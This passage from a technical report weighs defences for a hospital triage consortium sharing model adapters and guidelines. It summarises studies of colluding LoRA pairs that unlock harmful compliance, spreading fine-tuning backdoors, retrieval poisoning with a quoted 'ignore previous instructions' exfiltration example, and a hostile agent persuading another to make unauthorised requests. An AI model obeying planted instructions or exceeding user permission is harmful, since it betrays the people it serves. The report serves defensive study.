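Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, made pairs of adapters for three open models. One adapter in each pair taught a Shakespearean style and the other school mathematics. With either adapter alone, the models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard collection. With both, they complied with 98–100% of them according to one automatic judge and 80–91% according to a stricter one. The requests needed no trigger, and the merged models scored within one point of the original models on a general-knowledge test. On a harder collection that Ding had not used in training, the models complied with 48–69% of requests with both adapters and 3–12% with neither, according to the stricter judge.

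Checking the adapters one at a time did not detect the attack. The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on thousands of adapters flagged neither half of the pair Ding tested, though its training collection contained nothing similar. The harm also depended on merging the two halves with each other. When Ding merged each half with a benign coding adapter instead, the compliance rates were 16% and 4%, compared with 16% for the coding adapter alone. Splitting the attack across three or four adapters worked slightly better than using two.

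Image models have the same weakness. In *LoRango* (2026), matched pairs of adapters produced the attacker's image in 97.9% of cases on one model and 98.7% on another, while single adapters did so in 2.8–4.6% of cases.

Both attacks assume that one attacker made all the adapters involved. In a consortium, a single partner could send them months apart, or two partners could collude. A receiver with 20 adapters would have to test

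20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples

At ten minutes per test, testing the pairs would take 32 hours and the triples eight days. There are more than a million possible combinations, and testing them all would take 20 years.

A public hub faces all these combinations because it cannot know which adapters its users will load together. The hospital chooses its own combinations, so it has only one model to test if it merges all 20 adapters, or five if it allows five fixed combinations. If a router can pick any three adapters for each note, however, the hospital has all 1,140 triples to test again. It can also avoid merging by running each adapter separately and taking a vote over their outputs. Testing a merged model reveals harmful behaviour only if the test covers that behaviour. Ordinary harmful requests exposed Ding's pairs immediately, but a pair that also needed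 a trigger could still pass.

### Average, median and Krum

In federated learning, a coordinator merges everyone's updates in each round, usually by averaging them. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one bad participant who knows the other updates can set any weighted average to any value it likes. Suppose five hospitals each propose a change to one weight. The four honest ones propose 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.075. The fifth can make the average of all five −2 by sending −14.3.

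Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that extreme values cannot move so far.

| Rule | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds all five values and divides by five | −2.00 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | 0.97 |
| Krum | Takes the value closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.00 |

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, apply the median and the trimmed mean to each weight separately. They show that this limits the harm from bad participants to an amount that grows with their share of the network, provided that everyone's data come from the same distribution.

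Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one participant's whole update. With n participants, of whom up to f are bad, it gives each update V the score

score(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Vᵢ

and keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example, each value has two nearest neighbours. The value 1.0 scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the next best scores 0.10, and −14.3 scores more than 460. Developers often prefer MultiKrum, an extension of Krum that performs better in practice. It had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one.

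All these rules compare individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide from the coordinator.

### Few partners with different patients

Krum's proof requires more than 2f + 2 members to tolerate f bad ones, so a network needs five members to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two. With four members, the proof doesn't cover even one bad member, and the median and the trimmed mean become the same rule, which averages the two middle values. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a network of this size. When two of the four sites were hostile, the median and the trimmed mean did exactly as badly as plain averaging. In a backdoor test, the attack success rate was 94.9% with averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% with Krum, even though Krum's proof doesn't apply there.

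When honest partners have different data, some rules for combining their contributions can ignore the minority. Suppose two of five hospitals treat children and their data produce a change of −1, while the other three hospitals' data produce +1. The average is 0.2, but the median is +1, so the two children's hospitals have no influence. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) observed this effect in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, with 20 honest participants who held images of different handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. Averaging gave an accuracy of 98.8%, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Krum and the median largely ignored the rarer digits.

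An attacker can exploit this by copying an honest participant's update. When 5 of 25 participants did so, accuracy was 93% with averaging, 64% with the median and 37% with Krum. No filter can single out the copies, because they are identical to an honest update.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculate how much tolerance these differences cost. They compare the directions in which the honest participants' data would move the model, and let B² measure how fast the disagreement grows with the size of the average step. No method can guarantee a useful result for every such network unless the bad share satisfies

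f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

When B² = 0, the limit is one half, so a network of five can tolerate two bad members. When B² = 1, the limit is one third and the network can tolerate one. When B² = 3, the limit is one fifth and it can tolerate none. Below the limit, the unavoidable error grows in proportion to f/(n − (2 + B²)f), where f is the number of bad members and n is the size of the network. For one bad member in five, this factor is 1/3 when B² = 0 and 1 when B² = 2.

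Karimireddy and colleagues propose averaging the updates in small random groups, called buckets, before applying a robust rule. The bucket averages resemble each other more than the original updates do, but one bad update corrupts the average of its whole bucket. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that buckets of two can reduce the tolerable share of bad participants from 50% to 25%.

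A rule that limits each update's distance from a starting guess did better in the same digit tests, with 98.8% accuracy without attackers and 91.5% against the copying attack. If the limit is τ, one of n participants can move the merged result at most τ/n from that guess per round. For τ = 0.1 and five hospitals, that is 0.02. A hostile hospital that always pushes in the same direction could still move the weight by 2 over 100 rounds if nothing in the honest data counteracts it. Karimireddy and colleagues describe earlier attacks that work this way, with a bias too small to detect in any single round. Changes to decisions also add up, so ten successive updates that each change at most 5% of decisions can together change up to half.

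A participant that trusts its own data does not have to rely on an honest majority. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, weight each update by how well its direction agrees with a step calculated from trusted data, and ignore updates that point the other way. Their guarantee holds even if most participants are hostile, although training then takes longer. But it leaves an error that more training does not remove, and that depends on how far the trusted data differ from the honest participants' data. This error would be largest for a hospital with unusual patients that used its own notes as the reference.

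### Backdoors that honest partners pass on

Decentralised training has no coordinator, and each organisation averages its adapter with those of its neighbours. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16 organisations with three neighbours each. One of them poisoned 15% or 30% of its own training examples so that its model refused any request containing a trigger word.

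The backdoor spread to organisations that never trained on a poisoned example. After 24 rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused an average of 48–63% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and dataset. In one of the four settings, the worst-affected honest organisation reached 78%. Its refusal rate looked normal for the first twelve rounds and then rose sharply, so a test in round ten would have missed the backdoor. Honest organisations also passed the backdoor on, because their adapters now contained part of it.

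The defence, called CHORUS, tests each adapter's behaviour in two ways before merging it. In one test, the receiver writes a prompt with a few example answers, one of which refuses a request containing a random word, and then makes a new request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. All the organisations that received the adapter share their results and reject it if most of them measured a refusal rate above 25%.

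The other test looks for a refusal sentence that the adapter has memorised. The receivers collect sentences that the adapter tends to produce and measure, for each sentence y,

Δ(y) = average log-probability of y when the prompt shows it as an example − the same without the example

Showing a new sentence to a clean adapter makes the sentence much more likely. An adapter that has memorised the sentence already gives it a high probability, so the increase, Δ, is close to zero. The receiver divides the suspicious adapter's Δ by its own adapter's Δ and rejects the suspicious adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. In the main tests, the ratio was at most 0.024 for the attackers' refusal sentences and at least 0.110 for honest adapters.

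Used alone, the two tests caught 90% and 92% of the attacker's adapters in one setting. Together they caught all of them in all four settings and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. The refusal rate among the attacker's neighbours fell to 2.2% or less, about the level of a clean model. Another method, which rejects adapters for differing from their neighbours, rejected more than a third of the honest ones. Biswas and colleagues also tried the weight-based detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. It detected an attacker that ignored other members' adapters, but in 22 attempts it never detected one that merged them as honest members do.

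CHORUS makes training three to four times slower and assumes that most of each organisation's neighbours are honest. In a network of five hospitals that all exchange adapters, each has four neighbours, so at most one of them can be hostile. Both tests also check for refusals. A triage backdoor that makes the model answer 5 produces a normal short answer, as clean adapters do, so there is little reason to expect these tests to detect it.

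### Admit, reject or abstain

An admission gate lets each receiver use its own data to decide whether to accept each contribution. In *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?*, Xu and Leung (2026) tested such gates for up to 600 rounds in a simulated network of 13 sites. They used semi-synthetic data, with patient records from two public collections of synthetic records and outcomes generated by a known formula. The formula made it possible to calculate whether each transfer really helped. Some sites differed from the majority and had only 30 training patients each, so they had the most to gain.

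The gate tests each part of each partner's model separately. It compares the receiver's log loss with and without the imported part, one patient at a time. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave the actual outcome, so lower is better. The gate uses these differences to calculate a range for the average benefit. It admits the import if the whole range is above zero, rejects it if the whole range is below zero, and abstains otherwise. The receiver then moves its weights halfway towards the average of the admitted partners.

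Abstaining is important because evidence builds up slowly. A gate that had to decide from a single round's evidence admitted nothing in 600 rounds, which is equivalent to training without the other parties.

The gate also needs a reference model to compare with. The reference can be fixed, meaning the receiver's own model after 20 rounds of training alone, or current, meaning the model the receiver has now. Xu and Leung give a small example of how a fixed reference can fail. The receiver has one weight, which starts at 0 and is ideally 1, and its loss is ½(weight − 1)². A partner's weight is 2.5. Each import moves the receiver's weight halfway to the partner's.

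| Round | Weight after the import | Loss | Benefit by the fixed reference | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.500 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.031 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 0.383 | 0.469 | −0.352 |
| 3 | 2.188 | 0.705 | 0.469 | −0.322 |
| Limit | 2.5 | 1.125 | 0.469 | 0 |

The first import helps a lot. The gate always measures the effect of a half-step on the original model, so it reports a benefit of 0.469 in every round, even as the real model moves past its target. By round 3, the receiver would have done better alone. The final loss is 1.125, more than twice the local model's 0.5.

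With a current reference, the gate would reject the second import. But a current reference works poorly for good partners, because it measures only what the receiver has not yet learned from them. If the partner's weight were 1, the first import would bring a benefit of 0.375, the second 0.094 and the third 0.023. The gate would soon have too little evidence to keep admitting a partner that had always been right.

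Xu and Leung compared both references over 600 rounds in 20 repeated simulations, using simple statistical models at each site.

| Transfers admitted | Fixed reference | Current reference |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to the starting model | 77% | 36% |
| Harmful to the starting model | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Useful to the current model | 61% | 55% |
| Harmful to the current model | 29% | 2% |

The last row matters most to a hospital about to import something, and the current reference does better there. But sites with a small language model and adapters did much worse. After 100 rounds, the fixed reference admitted 60% of the transfers that were harmful to the current model, and the current reference admitted 43%. These figures are not directly comparable with the table, because they come from 60 selected transfers in each of five runs, many of them borderline. Still, the 2% rate evidently does not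 carry over to language models.

### Five hostile sites out of thirteen

Xu and Leung also made five of the 13 sites (38%) send their updates reversed and doubled. Plain averaging failed completely. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum left every group of honest sites worse off than if they had trained alone. Krum needs more than 2 × 5 + 2 = 12 sites to tolerate five attackers, so 13 was just enough, and the differences between the sites are a likely reason it failed.

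Only two of the fourteen methods, the gate and FedFomo, kept the average gain positive in every honest group. FedFomo is an older method that weights partners by how well their models do on the receiver's own data. Both methods evaluate each partner by its effect on the receiver, so they don't need an honest majority. The attack hardly changed the gate's results.

A reversed update is easy to recognise, though, because it makes predictions worse for ordinary patients. Xu and Leung did not test backdoors and do not claim protection against arbitrary attackers. The gate would probably admit a useful update that also contained a backdoor.

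### Auditing the finished model

Even if the gate's verdicts are accurate, the final model may not be good, because it results from hundreds of decisions that affect one another. Xu and Leung therefore add an audit after training, using data from patients not used in training or by the gate. Each site compares its final model with the model it trained alone. It deploys the final model only if the lower end of the range for its benefit is above zero, and otherwise uses the local model.

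The bound behind the audit is short. Suppose that the audit compares M finished models, that each comparison uses m independent patients, and that the benefit for each patient lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the chance that one measured average is wrong by more than r is at most 2e^(−mr²/2). The chance that any of the M averages is wrong by more than r is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to the permitted error η gives the radius

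r = √((2/m) ln(2M/η))

For 13 models, 20,000 patients and an error of 5%, this is

r = √(0.0001 × ln 520) = √(0.0001 × 6.25) ≈ 0.025

A site can therefore deploy its model if the measured benefit is above 0.025. The radius is 0.05 with 5,000 patients and 0.16 with 500. An emergency department with 60,000 patients a year would need four months to see 20,000, and it would also need to know the correct answer for each patient.

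The bound holds whatever happened during training, including attacks, because the models are finished before the audit begins. Like the audit of decisions, it requires data that has not been used before, from patients who resemble future ones, so if the hospital retrains after a failed audit, it cannot reuse the same patients for the next one.

In the experiments, Xu and Leung mostly used a tighter bound that accounts for how much the benefits actually vary. With 5,000 observations per model, sites deployed 65–72% of the final models. None of these had a negative true benefit on the audit patients, and the network kept 98% of its average gain. With 500 observations, almost no model passed. The formula could generate as many outcomes as the audit needed, which a real hospital cannot do.

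The same audit can check for stale imports, which the gate still admits although they now harm the final model. With the fixed reference, 1,851 of 7,958 admitted imports were harmful at the end. Using 5,000 observations, the audit found 691 of them, including 316 of the 355 most damaging, with no false positives. A hospital could use such a report to decide which partner's contributions to remove before training again.

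### Why the local model has to stay available

The guarantee that no site ends up worse off depends on each site having a local model to fall back on. If a site rejects its joint model and uses its local one, its benefit over training alone is exactly zero. Without a local model, a site whose joint model failed the audit would have to choose between an unproven model and none.

With language models, falling back even raised the average gain on separate test patients, from 0.68 to 0.75 with the fixed reference and from 0.85 to 0.94 with the current one. Of the 65 sites, the number that did worse than their local model fell from 19 to 6 with the fixed reference and from 15 to 3 with the current one. Some sites still did worse because the guarantee covers the audit patients' population as the benchmark defines it, and results on a separate test sample can differ.

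The hospital therefore has to keep a model that no partner has influenced and update it with its own new data. The incumbent can serve this purpose only until the hospital merges the first outside contribution into it. Keeping a separate local model requires storage and extra training, but little of either if the local model is an adapter on the same base.

### What average loss leaves out

The audit tests the finished model, so it can detect interactions between adapters and the slow effects of many rounds, but only to the extent that they change the average loss on ordinary patients. In the experiments by Biswas and colleagues, average loss did not reveal the backdoor. For Llama 2 on one dataset, the loss on ordinary text was 1.236 when the backdoor spread freely and 1.239 when every poisoned adapter was kept out, so an audit would have rated the backdoored models slightly better.

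A rare trigger is as hard to notice here as in an audit of decisions. If one patient in 100,000 has a note containing the trigger, the backdoor can lower the average benefit by at most 0.00002 on Xu and Leung's scale, about a thousandth of the 0.025 radius.

The average can also hide harm to patients with common conditions. Suppose stroke patients are 2% of the total and the new model's benefit for them is −0.5, while everyone else gains 0.05. The average benefit is 0.039, so the model passes an audit of 20,000 patients. The hospital can audit stroke patients separately, but it would have only 400 of them. Even without correcting for the extra comparisons, the radius for that group is 0.18, which is narrow enough to detect a loss of 0.5 but not a loss of 0.1.

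## How far can the influence of outside text in the prompt be limited?

Text in the prompt, such as a partner's treatment guideline, does not change the model's weights, which are what an audit of the finished model examines. Partners can also let their models answer each other's questions in plain text. *Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how models can cooperate this way even if their designs differ and neither owner can see the other's weights. Changing which models exchange messages doesn't require moving any part of a model, so the hospital can cut off a partner as easily as it can delete a guideline.

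The drawback is that text in the prompt takes effect immediately. A poisoned dataset has to get through filtering, training and an audit before it affects a patient, but a guideline in the prompt affects the first note the model reads with it. Deleting the guideline also doesn't help if its influence has already spread to the model's memory or to logs that the hospital later uses for training.

### Instructions, false facts and slant

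A planted instruction, or prompt injection, tells the model to do something other than its task. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that tells a model to ignore its previous instructions and send the user's search history to an attacker's website. A false fact doesn't change the task but makes the answer wrong, as when a planted page names Mount Fuji as the highest mountain. False information can also reach the model without an attacker. Google's AI search summaries once suggested putting glue on pizza because they relied on unreliable web pages.

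Text can be slanted without containing an instruction or a false statement. For example, a guideline on chest pain could spend two pages on harmless causes and one line on heart attacks, and every sentence could be correct.

Instructions, false facts and slant in outside text each need a different defence. If triage software cannot send messages, an instruction to send one has no effect even if the model obeys it. Comparing several guidelines can expose a false fact in one of them. Slant is harder to deal with because a reviewer may find no sentence to correct.

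### Neutral prompts that change a decision

Shah and colleagues measured how much apparently neutral text can sway a model. They had Gemma 4 31B write 100 neutral system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's question), and had another model write 100 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cloud providers a company should choose. A small judge model, GPT-5.4-nano, checked every combination of prompt and question for bias three times. The researchers dropped any combination flagged even once, which left about 60 prompts per question. They then added each prompt to Gemma's usual instructions and sampled 25 answers.

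In 101 cases where Gemma rarely chose a particular answer, it chose that answer 3% of the time on average. With the most effective prompt left after filtering for each case, the average rose to 58%. Qwen3.6-27B showed a similar rise, from 11% to 55%. The filter made little difference, since the best prompts before filtering reached 63%.

The researchers got the 58% by picking the most effective prompt separately for each case after seeing the results. Luck probably inflates the figure slightly, because they chose the prompts and measured their effect on the same answers. A randomly chosen prompt gave 15%. The most useful figure for judging a hostile supplier is 45%, which the researchers got by using the model's probabilities for the two answers to choose prompts, without sampling any full answers. A supplier with a copy of the hospital's model could do the same for a question it expected.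 The hospital would therefore learn little about the worst guideline from testing a few typical ones.

In one case, Gemma never chose Google's cloud service in 25 answers, but always chose it when given a system prompt that described a warm, patient counsellor who favours growth and innovation. The prompt mentioned neither provider. However, many of the questions had no clearly right answer, and a system prompt probably influences the model more than a document found by a search. A clear-cut urgency level may be harder to change.

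Examples in the prompt can also change behaviour on topics they don't cover. Shah and colleagues prompted Gemini 3 Pro with 10 or 20 innocent-looking questions and answers written by a model with a hidden preference for risk. A monitor that had been told the attacker's goal had found nothing wrong with them. Gemini then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 4.6% of the time when the hidden preference was for risky sports and 11.8% of the time when it was for risky finance, compared with almost never otherwise.

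### One document at a time

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. If the model reads ten documents together, one bad document can affect everything the model writes. Xiang and colleagues propose RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. A bad document can then corrupt only the answer based on it, whether the document contains an instruction, a lie or a slant.

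For a choice between fixed answers, the method takes a vote. Suppose an attacker can add k′ documents to the search results, which push the last k′ honest ones off the list. Among the honest documents that remain, let V₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and V₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker can add k′ votes to the runner-up but cannot change any honest vote, so the leading answer wins if

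V₁ − V₂ > k′

For example, suppose the hospital retrieves ten guidelines about a feverish child, and one is bad. Of the nine clean ones, five lead the model to answer level 2, three lead it to answer level 3, and one doesn't help. The bad guideline can raise level 3 to only four votes, so level 2 still wins. In real use, the hospital would see ten votes without knowing which one was bad. To be sure that ten clean guidelines would have given the same answer, it needs the larger lead of 2k′ + 1 that applies to votes between partners' models.

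Written answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to reply from these keywords alone. Suppose a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept. For a patient with suspected measles, "isolate" appears in six answers from clean documents, "test" in two and "discharge" in none. One bad document can add "test" to the kept keywords, but it cannot remove "isolate" or add "discharge". The model therefore replies from either "isolate" alone or "isolate" and "test". The certification procedure checks both cases and reports the worse result.

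Another version adds up the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token after reading each document. If the leading token is ahead by more than a threshold η, the method uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would write with no documents. A bad document can change any token's total by at most 1. With η = 4 and one bad document, a lead above 5 is safe. Between 3 and 5, the attacker can decide whether the leading token or the no-document token appears, but cannot insert one of its own. Below 3, the method always uses the no-document token.

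This protection substantially lowers the quality of long answers. In a test on writing biographies, Mistral-7B scored 78 out of 100 with ordinary retrieval and 63 with η = 4, only slightly better than the 59 it scored with no documents. Llama 2, which had much less stored information about the people, scored 72 with ordinary retrieval, 62 with η = 4 and 20 with no documents.

With one bad document in ten, Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% of questions that needed a short written answer. They calculated these figures on clean documents for questions with known answers, so the hospital can't use them to tell whether the answer to a new question is safe. Actual attacks succeeded in at most 15% of cases with the defence, while some had succeeded in more than 90% without it. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports a more successful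 later attack, in which a single poisoned document succeeded against a defence of this type in 20–43% of cases, depending on the question set. This is consistent with the proof, which left most of the written answers uncertified.

### Questions that need several documents

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) points out that reading each document separately fails on questions that require combining information from several documents. Suppose one guideline states that a drug raises potassium and another states that kidney patients must avoid anything that does. The model needs both to conclude that kidney patients should not take the drug. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single document could answer, and they suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones.

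A receiver can also put several documents in each group. In one test, groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy. However, ten documents make only four such groups, and one bad document can corrupt a whole group. As with training data, the hospital can group documents by supplier, so a partner that wrote six of the ten guidelines does not control six votes.

The loss of accuracy on simpler questions depends on how the method combines the answers. On the same multiple-choice collection, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 79% to 78% with the vote that Xiang and colleagues used, but to 56% with the keyword method in *Through the Stealth Lens*. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to run as ordinary retrieval, a moderate increase because each prompt is short.

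### Letting the model read more than one document

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses separate answers only to choose documents. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The method keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring documents that rank higher in the search. The main model then reads these documents together. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, first without an attack and then with an instruction planted in the last document. Short answers are scored by accuracy and biographies out of 100.

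| Method | Short answers, clean | Short answers, attacked | Biographies, clean | Biographies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG's advantage over RobustRAG was smaller when the planted instruction was in the top document, with accuracy on short answers of 59.6% and 57.6% respectively. The tests also removed documents that the model could not use alone to answer the question, so the model can still fail on questions that need two documents together.

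The proof holds when up to a fifth of the documents are bad, but only if there are enough documents and the contradiction checker is accurate enough. With eight honest documents out of ten, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 1 in 16 pairs of honest answers. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures cover all its judgements, so they don't show whether it meets the condition, but they give little reason for confidence that it does. A slanted guideline that contradicts nothing would also pass the check.

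*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) represents combinations of documents as points in space and chooses one at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded in 1% of cases on one question set, and accuracy was 71%. The paper proves a limit on how far poisoned documents can move the numerical representation of the combined text. This does not guarantee that the answer stays the same, so the hospital could not use it to certify an urgency level.

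Good results against one attack may not carry over to another. *TrustRAG* (2025), which filters documents and compares them with the model's own knowledge, reports an attack success rate of 1% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents to answer. A later test on HotpotQA, with a different attack and a different model, found a rate of 24.5%. *GuardRAG* (2026), which looks for suspicious groups of documents, reports that it may work less well when only a few of the retrieved documents are poisoned. This could easily happen in a small consortium with one bad partner.

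### An answering model that reads only checked claims

The later test comes from Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, who keep outside documents away from the model that writes the answer. One model reads the documents and turns them into short factual claims. Another scores each claim without seeing the documents, using

R = I × (1 − S)

where I measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject from other documents that agree with it. The method rejects a claim if R is above 0.65. A third model decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and a fourth writes the answer from them.

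| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 100% |
| TrustRAG | 26.0% | 73% |
| RobustRAG | 14.3% | 100% |
| Cordon-MAS | 2.1% | 60% |

Cordon-MAS's low attack success rate comes with many refusals, especially on HotpotQA, where it answered only 40% of clean questions. But when it did answer, it was right more often than the undefended system. It answered about 49% of all clean questions correctly, compared with 53% without a defence. The undefended system got the other 47% wrong without any warning, while Cordon-MAS mostly declined to answer the questions it didn't get right. In triage, the system could send a note to a nurse when it refuses to answer.

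Warning the model was less effective than keeping the documents away from it. On two of the question sets, telling the model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information reduced the attack success rate from 34% to 24%. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned a contradiction, but the model still gave the attacker's answer.

In a consortium, the scoring formula can lead the method to reject true claims that only one partner can make and accept false claims that other documents support. If only the children's hospital knows a certain fact about infants, S is 0, and the method rejects the claim whenever I is above 0.65. It also rejects an unsupported false claim with I = 0.9, but if half of the related claims from other documents support that claim, R falls to 0.45 and it passes. When Yu and colleagues planted false documents that supported one another, 70.3% got through the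 audit. Two partners could produce such documents by colluding or by copying the same error in good faith.

### Messages between agents

Partners may also connect agents, which are models that can request actions as well as write text. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested whether a hostile agent could persuade a second agent to exceed its user's permission. The second agent prepared a short briefing about a fictional event or resource, with help from other agents. In the attacks, the hostile agent asked for the briefing's release, which the user had not approved.

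The receiving agent had agreed to help prepare the briefing, but this agreement did not permit it to release anything. When the hostile agent cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead, the share of runs with an unauthorised request rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. The facts in the finished briefings were correct either way, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

Boots then compared three ways of presenting the other agents' messages, with 80 attacks each. When the messages came with only the sender's verified identity, the receiving agent made unauthorised requests in 47.5% of attacks. When it could also see where each claim came from, the rate rose to 76.25%. When it received trusted checks of the evidence and was told to compare each action with the user's permission, the rate fell to 15%. Without an attack, all three versions completed all 80 matching tasks, half of which required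 an approved action.

The rise when provenance was displayed is surprising, and the experiment doesn't explain it. The agent may have treated a well-documented source as a sign that it had permission. Boots tested only one way of displaying provenance, on one small model with 4 billion parameters and two fictional tasks, so the result does not show that provenance is harmful in general. Boots also tested the checks and instructions only together, so it is unclear which helped. With both in place, 27.5% of the event briefings and 2.5% of the resource briefings still contained unauthorised requests.

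### What outside text may decide

None of those requests led to an unauthorised action, because a separate gateway program compared each one with what the user had permitted and blocked it. The gateway did not depend on the model's judgement, so it worked equally well when the model had believed the hostile agent. Boots recommends checking the action, the agent that would carry it out and the details of the request, and never letting a message from another agent extend the user's permission.

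The hospital can apply the same principle to its guidelines. Outside text may influence which urgency level the model assigns, but the hospital's own software controls which tools the model can use, who receives its output and what it may do without approval. The hospital should control the details of an action as carefully as the action itself. If the model may send referrals, for example, the address should come from the hospital's directory, because a sentence planted in the outside text could otherwise redirect a referral that the gateway allows.

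A gateway cannot stop a false or slanted guideline from producing the wrong urgency level, because assigning levels is the model's job. But the hospital can run the model on each note with and without the guideline, and ask a nurse to confirm the result whenever the guideline lowers the urgency level. This doubles the computation, and a guideline written to correct excessive urgency would give nurses many more cases to confirm. None of these papers tested such a rule.

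### When context outlives the prompt

Some systems keep a memory that the model writes to and reads in later sessions. After reading a partner's guideline, the triage model might save a note that chest pain in patients under 40 is usually level 4. Deleting the guideline would leave that note in place, and the hospital might no longer know where it came from. Each note therefore needs a record of the outside text the model had read before writing it.

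Using logs as training data carries a similar risk. If the hospital trained the triage model on answers the model wrote with a partner's guideline in its prompt, this would resemble the subliminal learning experiments in which a student model acquired a bias from the answers of a copy of itself that had been given instructions.

The comparison is limited because those experiments used blunt instructions, such as to love owls, and none used logs from a working system. A guideline is usually milder, and a log of single-digit urgency levels probably carries less of a trait than pages of free text. Still, the hospital can take the simple precaution of recording which outside documents were in each prompt. Before training, it can then either leave out the answers written with those documents or have the model answer the same notes again without them. The hospital would lose little, because it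 can keep a useful guideline in the prompt and still remove it later.

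## How do privacy protection and proof of origin help, and where do they get in the way?

Privacy measures protect the supplier's patients from the receiver and the other partners. Signatures protect a file from anyone who might alter or replace it in transit. Limits on influence protect the receiver's model from the supplier. Any of these can work perfectly while another fails.

Suppose the regional hospital group generates its chest-pain notes under a formal privacy guarantee, so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular patient was in the group's records. An employee then changes the urgency level to 5 on the 300 notes that contain a certain reference code, and the group signs the file. The privacy guarantee still holds because the employee did not use the patient records to make the change, and the signature is valid because the group signed exactly this file. A triage model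 trained on the notes may still learn the backdoor.

### A privacy guarantee that also limits poisoning

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure that involves chance, such as a training run with added noise. A procedure M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and for any set of outcomes E,

P(M(D′) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D) ∈ E) + δ

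The unit can be one record or everything from one supplier, and δ is a tiny extra allowance. The definition protects patients because a model that would have been almost the same without a patient's record cannot reveal much about that patient.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the definition into a bound on poisoning. If an attacker alters k units, one can imagine the changes happening one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε and adds at most δ, so after k changes

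P(poisoned) ≤ e^(kε) × P(clean) + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Suppose clean training has a 1% chance of producing a model that sends a certain stroke patient to the waiting room. With ε = 1, the limits are as follows.

| Altered units | Multiplier | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | no useful limit |

The added term hardly matters here. If δ is one in a million, it adds about 0.001 percentage points for three units.

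Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private models. Their attacks did less damage than the bound allows, which may mean that the bound is loose or that better attacks exist. The attacks did work once the attacker could alter enough records.

The same arithmetic also limits how much one supplier can improve the model. Suppose that without the children's hospital's data, training has a 10% chance of producing a model that recognises a dangerous fever in infants. If the hospital counts as one unit and ε is 1, adding its data can raise that chance to about 27% at most. A strict limit per supplier, like voting, therefore blocks much of what the model could learn from only one supplier.

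A further difficulty is that these probabilities describe many possible training runs, while the hospital deploys one model. To certify an answer, Xie and colleagues use the average confidence over the randomness of training. Poisoning can divide the leading answer's confidence by at most e^(kε) and multiply the runner-up's by at most the same factor. Ignoring δ, the answer is therefore safe if

k < ln(F₁/F₂) / 2ε

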